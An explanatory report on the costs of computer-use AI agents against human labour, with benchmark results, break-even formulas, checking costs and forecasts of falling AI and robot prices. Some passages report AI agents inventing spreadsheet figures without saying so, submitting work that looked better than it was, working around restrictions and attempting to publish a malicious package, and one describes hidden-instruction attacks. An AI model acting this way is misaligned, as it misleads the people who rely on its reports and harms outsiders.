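Scripts and agents also fail differently. A well-tested script is predictable until a screen changes, after which it may fail on every run. An agent can often find a button that has moved, but it may make a mistake on a form it has filled in correctly before.

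A developer can combine them by having an agent do a task once and saving the successful run as a script. OpenAI documents a version of computer use in which the model writes code to operate the desktop or browser, and a program can run such code again without the model. The saved script needs variables for details that change, such as the invoice number. If the script works 95% of the time and Fable handles the rest, the average model fee falls from $1.08 to about $0.05. The agent could also help repair the script after a change.

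### Measured costs and times

Early measurements came from slower and less capable models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. The runs covered coding, science and customer service as well as web browsing, so the average is a rough guide to what agents cost in 2025 and isn't specific to computer use.

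Abhyankar and colleagues studied computer-use agents on 39 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Calls to large models took up most of the time, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the history of previous steps had grown.

The reported average cost of GTA1 is $2.43 per task, but the token counts and prices in the same study add up to about $307 for all 39 tasks, or $7.87 each. Both figures are high for such short tasks, partly because GTA1 used the large model to generate at least four alternative plans at every step.

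The study also concludes that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That probably overstates the waste, because the underlying measure also penalises agents for steps spent on tasks they fail. *UI-CUBE* (2025) compared agents' steps directly with people's and found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

Agents had become much faster by September 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues tested many models on the same computers, using 50 short tasks from OSWorld and 52 longer ones from its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The table's averages include failed attempts. The scores include partial credit, and the words in brackets are reasoning settings.

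| Tasks | Model | Score | Minutes per task | Model fees per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 1.5 | $0.53 |
| Short | Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 2.1 | $0.11 |
| Short | Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 1.4 | $0.39 |
| Short | Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 7.4 | $0.50 |
| Short | GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 61.8% | 1.2 | $0.01 |
| Long | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 75.0% | 15 | $7.39 |
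| Long | Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 59.9% | 34 | $2.91 |
| Long | Claude Opus 5 (low) | 52.1% | 23 | $10.01 |
| Long | Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal) | 34.0% | 25 | $0.39 |

More expensive agents don't always get better results. On the short tasks, Gemini matched the highest score in the test at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. On the long tasks, GPT-6 Astra was cheaper, faster and more successful than Claude Opus 5.

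In these results, cost also grew faster than the number of steps. Claude Opus 5 took about ten times as many steps on the long tasks as on the short ones, but cost 26 times as much.

The timer started when the agent received its instruction and stopped when it finished, so the figures leave out starting the computer, preparing the task and checking the result. Providers have since released newer models, including Fable 5.2.

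### The other bills

The model fee covers only the agent's decisions. The developer also needs a computer for the agent to use, normally a virtual machine, which is an isolated computer simulated in software on a larger one. Anthropic doesn't include computer use in its hosted agent service, so its customers must supply the machine. OpenAI offers a hosted browser as an alternative.

Machine time costs little compared with an expensive model. At an assumed $0.10 an hour, it adds less than $0.03 to a 15-minute task. But a machine left on all month costs about $75, whether or not the agent uses it. Some business programs may also require an extra user licence for the agent.

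Integration is the work of connecting the model to the machine and the company's software. With Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, the developer has to write or adapt the program that performs the clicks, handle errors and decide what the agent may do. Someone then has to test the agent on the company's own tasks and keep it working as models and software change.

Security adds costs because a web page or document can contain text meant to trick the agent into following someone else's instructions. Anthropic trains its models to resist these attacks and scans screenshots for them, but still advises developers to run the agent on a separate machine with few privileges, restrict which websites it can visit, keep passwords away from it and have a person confirm important actions. OpenAI's *Computer use* gives similar advice.

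Human confirmation can cost almost as much as the model. At the average US employer cost of $46.89 an hour, a one-minute check costs $0.78. A slow check can also raise the model fee, because Anthropic's standard cache lasts only five minutes. If someone takes six minutes to approve the last step of the 40-step task, Fable has to process the whole history again, which adds about $0.60.

A company also needs a log of what the agent saw and did, so it can find errors and settle disputes. Storing 40 screenshots is cheap, but reading them takes time, and they may show bank details or customer records that the company has to protect. The model provider may also keep copies. Anthropic retains data from Fable for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Requiring Anthropic to process the data in the United States adds 10% to the token price.

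A hypothetical company uses an agent to do the 40-step task. It spends $24,000 on integration, or $1,000 a month spread over two years, plus $75 a month on a virtual machine and $500 a month on staff who review logs and security.

| Cost per task | 500 tasks a month | 5,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Log and security review | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Virtual machine | $0.15 | $0.02 |
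| Total with Claude Fable 5.2 ($1.08 in model fees) | $4.23 | $1.40 |
| Total with Claude Haiku 5.5 ($0.02 in model fees) | $3.17 | $0.34 |

At 500 tasks a month, switching from Fable to Haiku cuts the model fee by 98% but the total cost by only 25%. At 5,000 tasks, it cuts the total cost by about 75%. Much of the cost of an agent that a company builds for itself is therefore fixed, as it is for a humanoid robot.

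## When is a computer-use agent cheaper than a person?

An agent saves money when an attempt, plus the time someone spends checking it, costs less than the human work it replaces. In mid-2026, leading agents did not save money on desktop tasks that take a person an hour or two. Newer agents may do so if a person can check the result quickly.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent attempts a task and a person checks the result. If it is good enough, the company uses it. If not, a person does the task from scratch. The average cost depends on four quantities:

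- a, the cost of an attempt
- v, the cost of checking it
- h, the cost of having a person do the task
- p, the probability that the result is good enough

Expected cost = a + v + (1 − p) × h

Without the agent, the task costs h. The agent is therefore cheaper when a + v + (1 − p) × h is less than h, which simplifies to:

a + v < p × h

The right-hand side is the average cost of the human work that the agent saves. If an attempt costs $1, a check costs $4 and a person costs $20, the agent breaks even at a success rate of (1 + 4) ÷ 20 = 25%.

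| Success rate | Expected cost per task | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $23 | −$3 |
| 25% | $20 | $0 |
| 50% | $15 | $5 |
| 80% | $9 | $11 |
| 95% | $6 | $14 |

This agent can fail three times out of four without losing money, because a failure wastes $5 and a success saves $15. Cheaper checking would help more than a cheaper model. A free model would lower the break-even success rate from 25% to 20%, while halving the cost of checking would lower it to 15%. If checking costs as much as doing the task, no agent can save money.

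The cost of an attempt should include the company's fixed costs as well as the model fee. Suppose a person takes five minutes to enter an invoice and one minute to check one. At the average US employer cost of $46.89 an hour, entering an invoice costs $3.91 (h) and checking one costs $0.78 (v). The table uses the costs of the hypothetical company that spends $24,000 on integration.

| Agent | Break-even rate at 500 invoices a month | Break-even rate at 5,000 invoices a month |
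|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Never breaks even | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Never breaks even | 29% |

At 500 invoices a month, an attempt and a check together cost more than $3.91 with either model, so the agent would lose money even if it never made a mistake.

The rule also helps a company choose between two agents. The more expensive agent is worth using only if its extra cost per task is less than its extra success rate times h. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the browser agent cost $5.77 more per task than the API agent and succeeded 4.8 percentage points more often, so it would be the better choice only for tasks that would cost more than about $120 for a person to do.

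A failed attempt can still be useful. If a person can repair the agent's work for $10 instead of starting again for $20, a failure costs $15 in total, so the agent saves money even if it never finishes a task alone. But if the person has to spend $5 undoing the agent's changes before starting again, the break-even success rate rises from 25% to 40%.

### Errors that the check misses

Some mistakes get past the person checking. If a share m of all tasks contains such an error, beyond those a person would have made anyway, and each one costs L, the rule becomes:

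a + v + (m × L) < p × h

The table shows what happens to the $20 task if the check misses one costly error in every thousand tasks.

| Cost of the missed error | Added cost per task | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | 25.5% |
| $1,000 | $1 | 30% |
| $10,000 | $10 | 75% |
| $15,000 | $15 | 100% |
| $20,000 | $20 | Never breaks even |

One mistake in a thousand hardly matters when an agent sorts photographs, but it could rule out using one to pay suppliers.

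When mistakes are cheap, it can be better not to check the agent's work. At a 95% success rate, the $20 task costs $6 in total with a check. Without one, it costs $1 plus 5% of the average cost of a mistake, so checking saves money only if the average mistake costs more than $100.

### Success on desktop tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of computer-use agents, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. After each attempt, a script checks the state of the computer, for example whether a file contains the right table. Computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks before completed 72.36% of them, while the best AI model tested completed 12.24%.

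Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a revised version of the test, lists a top score of 90.2% as of August 2026. Agents are therefore more reliable at these tasks than people doing them for the first time, though an employee who uses the software every day would probably be more reliable still.

Even an agent with a high success rate may save little, because the tasks are so short. The students took a median of 112 seconds, and that much of an employee's time costs about $1.46. On Aggarwal and colleagues' sample of these tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% for $0.11 a task. After allowing for failures, that leaves about $1.23, or 94 seconds of an employee's time, to explain the task to the agent and check the result. For a one-off task, writing the instruction could use up most of that time. A task that comes up every day is more promising because the company can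 reuse the instruction.

Longer tasks offer larger savings. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a harder version of the lab's earlier test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank records and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

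At $46.89 an hour, 1.6 hours of work costs about $75. The table applies the break-even rule to results from June 2026, counting only tasks the agent finished completely.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Model fees per task | Human work saved per task | Left to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $15.45 | −$56.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $13.65 | −$19.95 |
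| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $9.75 | −$15.75 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $3.45 | $1.05 |

The most capable agent lost the most money. MiniMax M3 came closest to paying for itself, but only because it was so cheap, and $1.05 buys about 80 seconds of checking. (The calculation is rough because it combines a median time with average fees.)

Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points but finished only a fifth of the tasks. Partial progress has some value if a person can see what is missing and complete it. However, the agents typically forgot constraints, overlooked information that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user, and these mistakes were hard to spot. The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

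Results improved quickly over the next few months. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks and scored 77.9% with partial credit, according to Vellum, which makes tools for building AI applications. These scores aren't directly comparable with June's because the test's makers revised it in August. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for its run, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0. The best full-completion rate on that leaderboard is 32.0%.

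Anthropic reports that the newer Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. Those scores include partial credit and cover only the test's "offline" tasks. In version 2.0, 82 of the 108 tasks were offline, according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

Fees have fallen too. GPT-6 Astra cost $7.39 per task in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on long tasks. If an agent at that price fully completed 40% of tasks that cost $75 each when a person does them, it would save an average of $30 of human work per task, leaving about $22.60 after the fee to pay for checking. The company would save money if someone could check each task in less than 29 minutes.

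### Success on freelance projects

OSWorld's scripts can only check whether a result meets conditions written in advance. A client may reject work that meets every listed condition but looks unprofessional. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, therefore had people judge the results. They gathered 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

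The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the launch in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The freelancers' work cost an average of $632.60 a project, so the human work saved is worth p × $632.60. The spending limits below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except the limit for Fable 5.2, which is an assumption.

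| Model | Success rate | Human work saved per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $150 (assumed) |

If an agent spent its full budget on every project, it would have been a poor investment before Fable 5.2. With Fable 5.2, $111 per project would be left for checking the work, enough for about two hours and 20 minutes at $46.89 an hour. Actual spending was lower because the testers chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. A client also has to review a freelancer's work, so only the extra checking is an added cost of using an agent.

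Projects differ widely from the average, and half of them cost $200 or less. On a $200 project, a 41.3% success rate saves about $83 on average, so an agent that cost $150 to run would lose money. Large projects look more promising, particularly because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, models completed none of the tasks that took people more than 163 minutes. Freelance projects vary so much in type that length is a poor guide to how hard they are for an AI. For example, an agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but it can finish some long coding projects in minutes.

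### What checking costs

Professional work can take a long time to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured this using tasks written by experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing the AI's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

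Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula as the one above. Their cost ratios imply these costs per task:

| Model | Success rate | Cost of the attempt | Total with review and redoing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

Using GPT-4o would have cost the company more than the $361 a professional costs, even though the model itself was almost free. GPT-5 saved 15%. A model had to succeed about 24% of the time to break even, almost entirely because of the cost of review.

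These savings assume that a person redoes everything the AI does less well than a professional. Many employers would accept somewhat worse work. When experts looked again at a sample of GPT-5's failures, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If a company redid only the bad or catastrophic work, it would redo about 18% of all tasks and spend an average of about $151 per task, less than half the cost of a professional.

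About 3% of the failures, or about 1.8% of all tasks, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If reviewers missed a tenth of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed failure would cancel out the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task under the stricter standard.

GDPval tasks are easier for agents than office work in one respect, because each task comes with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse on prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left it to work out the missing context. The tasks also require agents to produce documents and other files, so they are better evidence about the cost of review than about operating software through a screen.

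*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people more directly. The researchers hired three professionals for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to four agents. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 a task. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agents, which cost $0.94 and $2.39 a task. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's.

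Some of the failures were hard to detect. One agent couldn't read the numbers in pictures of bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. To find the invented numbers, a person has to compare the spreadsheet with each bill, which takes almost as long as typing in the numbers.

The professionals could use AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. The slowdown is weak evidence because only about three of the 48 recorded sessions, based on the reported percentages, involved handing over the whole task. Wang and colleagues also suggest that less skilled workers may have been more likely to do so.

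Replacing the human checker with another AI would remove much of the cost, but AI checkers aren't yet reliable for complex projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human decisions on older models, but it accepted far too much work from newer ones. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%, so at least 56% of the work it approved wasn't good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right program, the kind of work agents still find hard.

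AI reviewers also increase p, which means more of the work that people check is good enough to use. When a second agent criticised each project and the first one revised it, the results improved.

### Doing the same task many times

A company that wants an agent to enter thousands of similar invoices needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

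The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. By calculation, they would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, an average of 85.8% of the time. Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% correctly on a single try and would get 16 in a row 73.7% of the time.

These are single questions, and the researchers chose ones that some models had got wrong, so an agent's error rate on ordinary forms could be much lower. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which matters for computer use because an agent that works from screenshots has to read images correctly. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only three on visual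 ones.

About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. This affects whether a second attempt is worth making. For the $20 task with a 50% success rate, trying twice before calling in a person lowers the average cost from $15 to $12.50 if failures are random. If the agent always fails on the same half of the tasks, a second attempt raises the average cost to $17.50.

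Predictable failures are easier to manage than random ones. If an agent always misreads one supplier's invoices, the company can send those to a person and spend less on checking the rest. If the errors are random, the company has to check everything to find them.

Models' responses sometimes express doubt, which could help a company decide what to check. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt or alternatives in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't measure how often correct responses express doubt, so it isn't clear how many good results a company would check unnecessarily.

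### Hidden instructions and unintended actions

If an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and they work once, they may work on every copy of the agent that reads them, so losses can come all at once.

Suppose a company processes 5,000 invoices a month and one attack a month costs it $20,000. That adds $4 to the cost of each invoice, more than the $3.91 it would cost for a person to enter it. The company could lower the risk by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. If one invoice in a hundred needed approval and each approval cost $4, this would add $0.04 per invoice.

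An agent can also do harm when no one is attacking it, and checking the finished work may be too late to prevent it. In tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent could upload a project to a code-sharing site but expose a secret access key in one of the files. A reviewer who only confirmed that the upload had worked would miss the leak.

Anthropic found two recurring problems when it investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. The model tended to ignore or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. In October 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, most often when it worked around a restriction.

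These incidents happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so they don't show how often an office agent would cause harm, but they do show that L can include damage to people outside the company. Limiting which sites and accounts an agent can reach reduces that risk before the agent acts, which checking its finished work cannot do.

### Cancelled projects and company trials

The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The GDPval results show how a company could have good reason to cancel a project and still do so too early. On the GDPval tasks, a company would have lost about $41 per task by using GPT-4o, but saved $54 per task by waiting for GPT-5.

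Public tests also don't measure how often an agent would succeed at a company's own work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the scores Anthropic lists range from 31.4% for Fable 5.1 to 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that needs a 40% success rate to break even could make or lose money depending on which model it chose and how closely its tasks resembled those in the test.

A small trial can show whether an agent succeeds often enough. If it completes 70 out of 100 typical tasks, its true success rate is probably between about 61% and 79%, far above the 25% needed for the $20 task.

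Rare errors take much longer to measure. If one task in a thousand contains a costly mistake, a trial of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A company would need about 3,000 tasks without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. At $4 a check, that would cost $12,000. The checks would also have to be thorough enough to catch mistakes that a routine check would miss.

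## How fast are the costs falling?

The cost of reaching a fixed score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Humanoid hardware is getting cheaper much more slowly, and its cost will probably fall by 10–15% each time total production doubles. But the best AI agents use more tokens per task, and better software can make robot work cheaper even if the robot's price stays the same.

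### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in the cost of building planes. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for one plane fell by about 20%. Many other products have followed the same pattern, now called Wright's law, at different speeds. The percentage drop in unit cost per doubling is the learning rate:

Unit cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

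The doublings refer to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Costs fall because workers gain practice, engineers simplify the design, and larger orders justify better machinery.

Suppose a humanoid costs $50,000 to build once makers have produced 50,000 of them, roughly the number they had shipped by late 2026. Cumulative production would have to double eight times to reach 12.8 million robots.

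| Robots built so far | Doublings | Cost at a 10% learning rate | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 400,000 | 3 | $36,500 | $30,700 | $25,600 |
| 3.2 million | 6 | $26,600 | $18,900 | $13,100 |
| 12.8 million | 8 | $21,500 | $13,600 | $8,400 |

How long this takes depends on sales. If yearly production doubles every year, eight doublings take about eight years, and a 15% learning rate cuts the cost by 15% a year. If production grows by only 20% a year, the eight doublings take about 30 years, and the cost falls by about 4% a year.

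### Which learning rate suits a humanoid

Lithium-ion batteries have had a learning rate of about 20%, measured by price per unit of storage. Part of that improvement came from packing more energy into the same amount of material. A robot's gearbox can't improve this way, because it still has to hold up the same weight.

Cars are a better comparison for humanoid robots, because both combine many precise mechanical and electrical parts. Ford's Model T had a learning rate of about 15% between 1909 and 1923. Ford kept the design much the same over that period, whereas humanoid makers still redesign their robots every year or two and lose some of what they have learned.

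Industrial arms share the most parts with humanoids, but they are a mature product. About five million are at work in factories, and at the pace the International Federation of Robotics expects, makers will need more than six years to build another five million. Even a 20% learning rate would cut their cost by less than 4% a year. At the same learning rate, humanoids could get cheaper much faster, because so few have been built that the total can double in months.

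Unitree's accounts suggest that the production cost of humanoids themselves falls by roughly 8% with each doubling of cumulative sales. The company's cumulative humanoid sales grew from about 415 at the end of 2024 to almost 4,000 by September 2025, a little over three doublings, while its average production cost fell by 24%. The true rate could be higher, because Unitree's humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, which it had already made in large numbers. The average cost also reflects a change in the mix of models.

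RethinkX, a think tank that expects robots to replace most human labour, cites a much steeper fall of about 70% between 2023 and 2025. That matches the drop in Unitree's average price reported by Robotics & Automation News. Most of that drop came out of Unitree's profit margin, so the price can't keep falling at the same pace for long.

RethinkX also argues that costs will fall faster once robots build other robots. But materials made up about 80% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, so even free assembly would save at most the other 20%, unless robots also replaced workers at the companies that make the parts.

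Agility's target for Digit v5 is ambitious but consistent with Wright's law. The company wants to cut the cost of parts from $150,000 to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year. It has built about ten so far. Going from ten robots to 10,000 takes ten doublings, and at a 15% learning rate these would bring the cost down to about $29,500.

But the robot's total cost would fall at that rate only if every part got cheaper that quickly. Other industries already buy so many cameras, chips and battery cells that humanoids add little to the total. Suppose actuators and sensors make up 65% of the cost of a $50,000 robot and get 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, while the cost of everything else stays the same. After eight doublings, the robot costs about $23,000, compared with $8,400 if every part gets cheaper at the same rate. Demand from other industries may also lower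 the cost of the remaining parts, but humanoid makers have little control over that.

### What could stop the fall

Wright's law is useful only while production can keep growing. A million humanoids a year, with 20 to 40 main actuators each, would need 20 to 40 million precision gearboxes or screws. The industrial robots installed in 2025 needed about 3.6 million, assuming six joints each. If demand grows faster than suppliers can add capacity, these parts could rise in price even while they become cheaper to make.

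Hands could keep costs high because they wear out. The hands of Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 cost an estimated $9,500, and its other parts $45,500. If the hands last only a year, a robot with a five-year life would need five pairs, which would cost $47,500, more than all its other parts combined. In that case, making the hands last twice as long would save more money than halving the cost of the legs.

More capable designs can also cancel out the savings from experience. At a 15% learning rate, cumulative production must slightly more than double to offset the 20% rise in parts costs from Digit v4 to v5.

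Rare-earth magnets are a risk because China makes about 90% of the permanent magnets used in humanoids, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them. William Blair lists neodymium magnets among a humanoid's main inputs and argues that lower costs will require secure supply chains as well as higher volumes. Magnets account for little of a robot's cost, but a maker that runs out of them has to stop production. Motors without rare earths are usually heavier for the same force.

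Tariffs and bans on Chinese parts could undo years of cost reductions. The first and last rows below use Morgan Stanley's estimates of what a humanoid's parts cost with and without Chinese suppliers.

| Change | Cost of parts | Doublings needed to make up for it at a 15% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46,000 | 0 |
| A 25% tariff on every part | $57,500 | 1.4 |
| A ban on Chinese parts | $131,000 | 6.4 |

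Production would have to grow almost 90-fold to make up for a ban. It might take less in practice, because suppliers outside China would start from low volumes and could double their output quickly. Buyers in the United States would still pay more than their Chinese competitors for years.

### The price of a fixed level of AI ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has measured the price of AI in two ways. For the first, published in 2025, it looked for the lowest price per token at which any later model matched the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

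Price per token can be misleading because one model may use many more tokens than another to answer the same question. The newer measure, the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score, avoids this problem. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates this cost using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

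That is an extreme case. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The cost fell by 66% a quarter just after a score was first reached, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

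Other studies have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the price of a given benchmark score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked token prices at different levels of the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with an ability scale based on benchmark scores to estimate how token prices changed at a fixed level of ability.

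| Measure | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Lowest price per token for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Token prices of the cheapest class of models | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

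The 13-fold and 1.7-fold figures differ mostly because they count different prices. Roodman and Bye always use the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu includes every model on sale, and most models' prices aren't cut after launch. Zhu finds that new models usually launch at about the same price as the ones they surpass. Customers therefore get more ability for the same money, and only those who want no more ability than before save a lot.

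Zhu's index also didn't fall between January and July 2026. This doesn't contradict Roodman and Bye, because Zhu had data on tokens used per task for only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest for some score. That was too few to show whether the cost of a completed task rose or fell.

The 13-fold figure is more relevant for a company that enters invoices, if it is willing to switch models. Its work stays the same from year to year, so the company can move to the cheapest model that does the work well enough. A company that always wants the most capable agent should expect something closer to Zhu's figure.

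Computer-use agents have also become much cheaper, though the evidence is rougher. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the points on OSWorld 2.0 at a cost of $72.40 per task. In September tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 59.9% for $2.91 per task, about a twenty-fifth of the cost. The typical saving was probably smaller, because the September tests used a different set-up and only 52 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.8 was an expensive starting point.

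One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that prices are falling partly because AI companies sell at a loss and investors pay the difference. Such subsidies could explain some of the fall, but not a 13-fold drop every year. If costs stayed the same, a company that broke even at first would have to charge less than 8% of its costs after one year and less than 0.6% after two.

Most of the drop has other causes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists cheaper chips, more efficient ways of running models, and small models trained to imitate large ones. Epoch AI also expects limits to the drop, because a model may need a certain size to work well as an agent, and small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

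Data centres are also getting more agent work out of their chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold (*Our latest work*). Each unit of computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### How the bill can rise while tokens get cheaper

The price per token is only one part of what an agent costs:

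Cost of an attempt = price per token × tokens used

As agents improve, people give them longer tasks, which take more steps and far more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens generated per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. In this invented example, the price per token falls by 60% in a year:

| Task | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost | Human time replaced | Cost per human hour replaced |
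|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, first year | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 5 minutes | $12 |
| Same task, second year | $4 | 50,000 | $0.20 | 5 minutes | $2.40 |
| Long task, second year | $4 | 3 million | $12.00 | 2 hours | $6 |

The largest bill is 12 times as high in the second year, but the agent costs less per hour of human work. If the long task took 30 million tokens, it would cost $120, or $60 per human hour, which is more per hour than the agent's older use cost.

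*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) asks which of these is happening. Ord starts from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. Ord divides the agent's cost for a task by the time a person needs for it, and compares this hourly cost with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

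Each agent cost much more on tasks near the limit of its ability than on tasks well within it. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 at its cheapest and $350 on the longest tasks it could manage. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that the growth in time horizons comes partly from higher spending, so companies may have to wait before they can afford what the best agents can do.

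Ord calls this moderate evidence. It covers only a few models, and he suspects that the costs for OpenAI's models were estimates that may be several times too high.

Epoch AI replies that the wait should be short. Ord's data cover only models that were among the best when they came out, so they don't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of the questions correctly in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell to about a third, even though GPT-5.2's price per token was more than three times as high.

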